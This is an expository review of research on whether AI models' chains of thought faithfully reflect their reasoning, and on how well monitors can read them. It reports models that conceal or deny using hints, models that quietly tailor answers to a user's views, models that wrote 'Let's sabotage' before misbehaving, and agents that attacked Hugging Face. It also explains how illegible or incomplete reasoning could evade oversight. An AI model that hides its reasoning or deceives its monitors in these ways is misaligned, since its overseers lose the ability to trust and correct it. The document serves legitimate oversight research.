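Young used the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. The models acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and the lowest was 35.5%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers.

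These percentages depend on how each study classifies its cases. Young cites an analysis in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two studies therefore means little.

A model doing a task also gets information from emails, files and search results. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences before asking for an opinion, for example on a vote about resettling refugees. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as a browsing history. It appeared in the user's message or in the result of a search the model had supposedly made.

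They asked for more than a mention of the evidence. The reasoning had to state a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that took the user's side, and V is the share of those whose reasoning stated the decision, then the share that took the user's side without saying so is

U = F × (1 − V)

If F is 0.5 and V is 0.6, for example, U is 0.2. For all 15 models, V was lower for raw material than for a summary, and lower for search results than for the user's message. The gap between the user's message and search results ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Failure to understand the material probably doesn't explain these differences, because all 11 models that took a separate test identified the user's side more than 80% of the time.

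However, F was only between 0.43 and 0.58 in each condition, so some answers may have agreed with the user for other reasons. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without any evidence about the user. With a second judging model, V was higher for every model, but the main differences remained.

Researchers disagree about what an unmentioned hint shows. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, and those arguments might determine its answer. The chain would leave out why the model looked for those arguments but still explain why it chose B. A model may also mention a hint only while checking an answer it reached in another way.

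*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model's answer to the same question can vary by chance between runs, so a single change of answer after a hint proves little. The online essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* accepts that Turpin's results rule out the idea that the question affects the answer only through the written steps. But the question could still affect the answer partly through those steps.

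### How well people explain their own choices

People also leave out influences when they explain their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

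In a 2005 study of choice blindness, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many who missed a swap explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only that face had.

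Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their own behavior with common theories about why anyone would act that way. Their evidence was that outsiders who only heard about a situation tended to give the same reasons as the people in it. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison between models' explanations of their own answers and explanations by other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations helped more in predicting what it would do in similar cases, even when the other model was stronger. So a model's account of itself is more than a common theory, at least for the decisions in this study.

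People can be more consistent when they state a rule they know they are applying. *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) compared how well people and image-reading models follow their own rules for how much of an object must be a certain colour before they call it that colour. People followed their rules, but the models often applied a colour word to objects with far less of that colour than their rules required. Claude Opus 4.6, the most faithful model tested, often estimated the coloured area and then clearly contradicted its rule. The comparison with human confabulation is therefore only partly reassuring, because people can also give some reports that match what they do.

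### When a task forces a model to write

Most hint tests use questions that a model can answer without writing anything, and copying a hinted answer takes even less work. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's *propensity* to think out loud, when it could do without, from the *necessity* of doing so on harder tasks. Their argument that monitors should read chains of thought relies mainly on necessity. It runs roughly like this:

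1. In a standard transformer, a result from a high layer can get back to the lower layers only through a token.
2. A task that needs enough steps in a row therefore forces the model to write down intermediate results.
3. The most dangerous things a model might do, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably need long planning of this kind.
4. So the chain of thought must contain information that the model uses to do them.
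5. Models learn from human text to use words much as people do, so people can normally understand this information.

The argument depends on the design of the model, because latent reasoning adds a second route from high layers to low ones. Even in a standard transformer, how much a model can do without writing changes over time. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models on chains of lookups, in which each result tells the model what to look up next. Without writing anything, the best models could reliably follow five or six lookups. Planning a long project takes many more steps than that, but any improvement reduces the number of tasks for which a model has to write.

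Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning. A model in charge of important equipment could do great damage with one short command. They also note that even when a model needs a chain of thought to complete a task, the chain may leave out relevant information. The model might have to write down the steps of a plan but not its purpose.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) defends the practical value of reading a model's chain of thought. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, thinks critics set the standard too high when they expect the text to record every step that led to an answer. METR finds it more useful to treat the text as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, and to ask whether it contains enough for developers to monitor the model. METR's experiments suggest that it might.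 On this view, a model's failure to mention a hint it can use without effort is weak evidence of what it would write while planning something complicated.

### Information that only the writer can read

Even if a chain of thought must carry information, people may not be able to read it. The note "M, 3, usual" may be all its writer needs to meet Maria at three o'clock in their usual café, but a stranger would learn almost nothing from it. Models can also give words meanings that people would not guess, as Gemma did when it used "lack" to mean "be brief".

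Paraphrasing a model's steps can test whether it relies on their ordinary meaning. If it does, it should perform about equally well after the rewording. Lanham and colleagues found this in 2023, so nothing important seemed to depend on the exact wording, at least in models of that time. They also replaced the steps with rows of dots, which brought no gain in accuracy, so the model was not just benefiting from extra computation.

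Training can change how a model uses words. If only correct answers earn a reward, training will preserve an odd abbreviation that helps the model, even if people can't understand it. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this kind of training made models drift away from readable English. They also warn that grading the reasoning steps directly during training could make them look better without making them a better guide to how the model decides.

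Recent models show signs of drift in how they use words. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues described OpenAI's o3 using words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways that made little sense to a human reader. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI added "plain-language interpretations" beside the originals when it published extracts from its agents' reasoning in a report on misbehaviour. Readers who rely on such interpretations depend on whoever wrote them as well as on the model.

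To track this drift, Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish a readability score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores, but only after researchers had checked its scores against human ratings. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests why that check is important: an AI monitor might understand text that people can't. The paper measures readability separately from coverage, or how much of the reasoning the text includes.

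A model's words can differ from its reasoning. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning legible and informative but harder to monitor than that of its past models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is also less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

### Translating activations into sentences

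If a model's written steps become less informative, researchers can try to translate its activations instead. The Jacobian lens produces lists of words from them. Researchers also train a model to translate them into sentences, which can state how things are related.

Examples with a known translation are hard to find. In *LatentQA* (2024), Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt created some by giving a model an instruction, such as to adopt a certain persona, and recording its activations. They then trained a second copy of the model to use the activations to answer questions about the instruction. The researchers knew the right answers because they had written the instructions, but nobody has such answers for a thought that a model forms by itself.

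Zhao and colleagues avoid a separate translator, because their model decodes its own latent thoughts without seeing the question again. In the simplest version of the method, training reduces the sum of two penalties:

total = penalty for the answer + penalty for the written steps

Each penalty is larger when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct text. For mathematics, the correct steps are short equations that come with the problem.

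Withholding the question is sensible because it keeps the translator from solving the problem again. But the vectors might contain the question or the answer, and the translator could then work out suitable steps from those. The translator also learns to produce the steps in its training data, so if the model used something like the helix for addition, a translator that had seen only textbook solutions would probably still write about carrying the one.

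Aswal and colleagues show that a plausible translation can be misleading. Other researchers had found the intermediate results of sums in CODI's latent thoughts and taken this as evidence that the model was calculating step by step. Aswal and colleagues found such results even more often in a model whose filler tokens carried nothing from one step to the next. In every model they tested, the results also followed the order of the correct steps less closely as the solution went on. They conclude that latent thoughts are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

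A translation therefore needs checks that don't depend on how sensible it sounds. Researchers can apply the same translator to a model that lacks the supposed mechanism, as Aswal and colleagues did. They can also change the activation until the translation changes, say from "spider" to "ant", and see whether the answer changes to match. A further check is to translate in both directions:

1. Turn an activation into a sentence.
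2. Have another network rebuild the activation from the sentence alone.
3. Put the rebuilt activation into the model and compare what it does with what it did before.

If the model behaves as before, the sentence contained the information that mattered. But the two networks might have developed a private code, so someone should also reword the sentence and check whether the second network can still rebuild the activation. This is the paraphrasing test applied to the translation instead of the chain of thought.

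### Leaving something out and getting it wrong

A translator that must always produce a sentence will produce one even for content that has no good wording. It might describe the content vaguely, which loses detail but leaves several possibilities open, including the true one. Or it might choose a familiar description that doesn't fit, which rules out the true possibility.

When Claude added 36 and 59, it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately. That summary is correct, though it leaves out how the estimate works. It would be false to say that Claude carried the one, even though that description is more detailed and sounds more like an explanation, so detail is a poor sign of accuracy.

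Omissions can mislead as well. If someone lists three reasons for a decision and leaves out the decisive one, every sentence may be true, but the listener will assume the list covers what mattered. Such an omission is worse in an explanation, which is usually presented as complete, than in a scratchpad, which isn't. An outright denial is worse than an omission in either. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions models that used a hint in a question to answer it but wrote that they saw no hint.

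A rebuilt activation can help researchers tell whether the sentence is vague or false. The model should behave roughly as before, but less precisely, if the sentence is only vague, while a false sentence should change its behavior in cases where the true method and the described one would give different results. For addition, researchers would need sums on which the two methods tend to produce different mistakes.

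### Predicting what a model will do

How much these faults matter depends on what the reader wants the words for. One use is to predict behaviour. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help with this, using 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases. In one pair, for example, two patients might differ only in age. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and had to predict its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

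gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, it would achieve 9 of the 30 possible percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Using the models' chains of thought instead of their explanations led to the same conclusions.

Between about 5% and 15% of explanations, however, led every predicting model to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve. The principle fitted the first answer but was false as a general account of the model's choices, and a reader who saw only that answer and its explanation could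 not have known this.

### Detecting a bad intention

A monitor that looks for bad intentions can work even if a model leaves much of its reasoning out of its written words, because one revealing sentence may be enough. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Such intentions can also be stated in a few ordinary words, whatever happens in the activations. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI said its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 if the monitor had been running.

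An innocent-looking chain of thought, by contrast, is poor evidence of good intentions, especially on a task the model could do without writing. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could then create a false sense of safety. Activations can provide further evidence. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens displayed words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. Here too, a couple of words were enough to raise suspicion, though they explained almost nothing about the code.

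Davies and Bearman want developers to measure whether reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor, by comparing monitors that see only the model's actions, only its reasoning, or both. In the experiments on user preferences, access to the reasoning gave one of two monitors a detectable advantage only when the evidence was in the user's own message. Those experiments involved models adapting their opinions to the user, a much milder problem than sabotage, so the result may not carry over.

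### Explaining a skill

Explaining a skill is harder, because a summary often leaves out the details that make up the skill. A model that matches faces could truthfully write that it compared the overall proportions. A monitor checking the model's intentions would learn that it was doing its job, but nobody could use the sentence to match faces or to work out why the model confused two particular people.

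Some skills can be put into words. In algebra, the written steps are most of the method, and a reader can follow and correct them. When other skills are hard to explain, the problem may be the particular model or reader, as it seemed to be with the concepts that models struggled to pass to each other. A better translator or a more experienced reader might get further. Where words are still not enough, people can learn from examples, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's moves. An engineer who wants to know when a face-matching model will fail would do better to test it on thousands of pairs of photographs than to ask it how it works.
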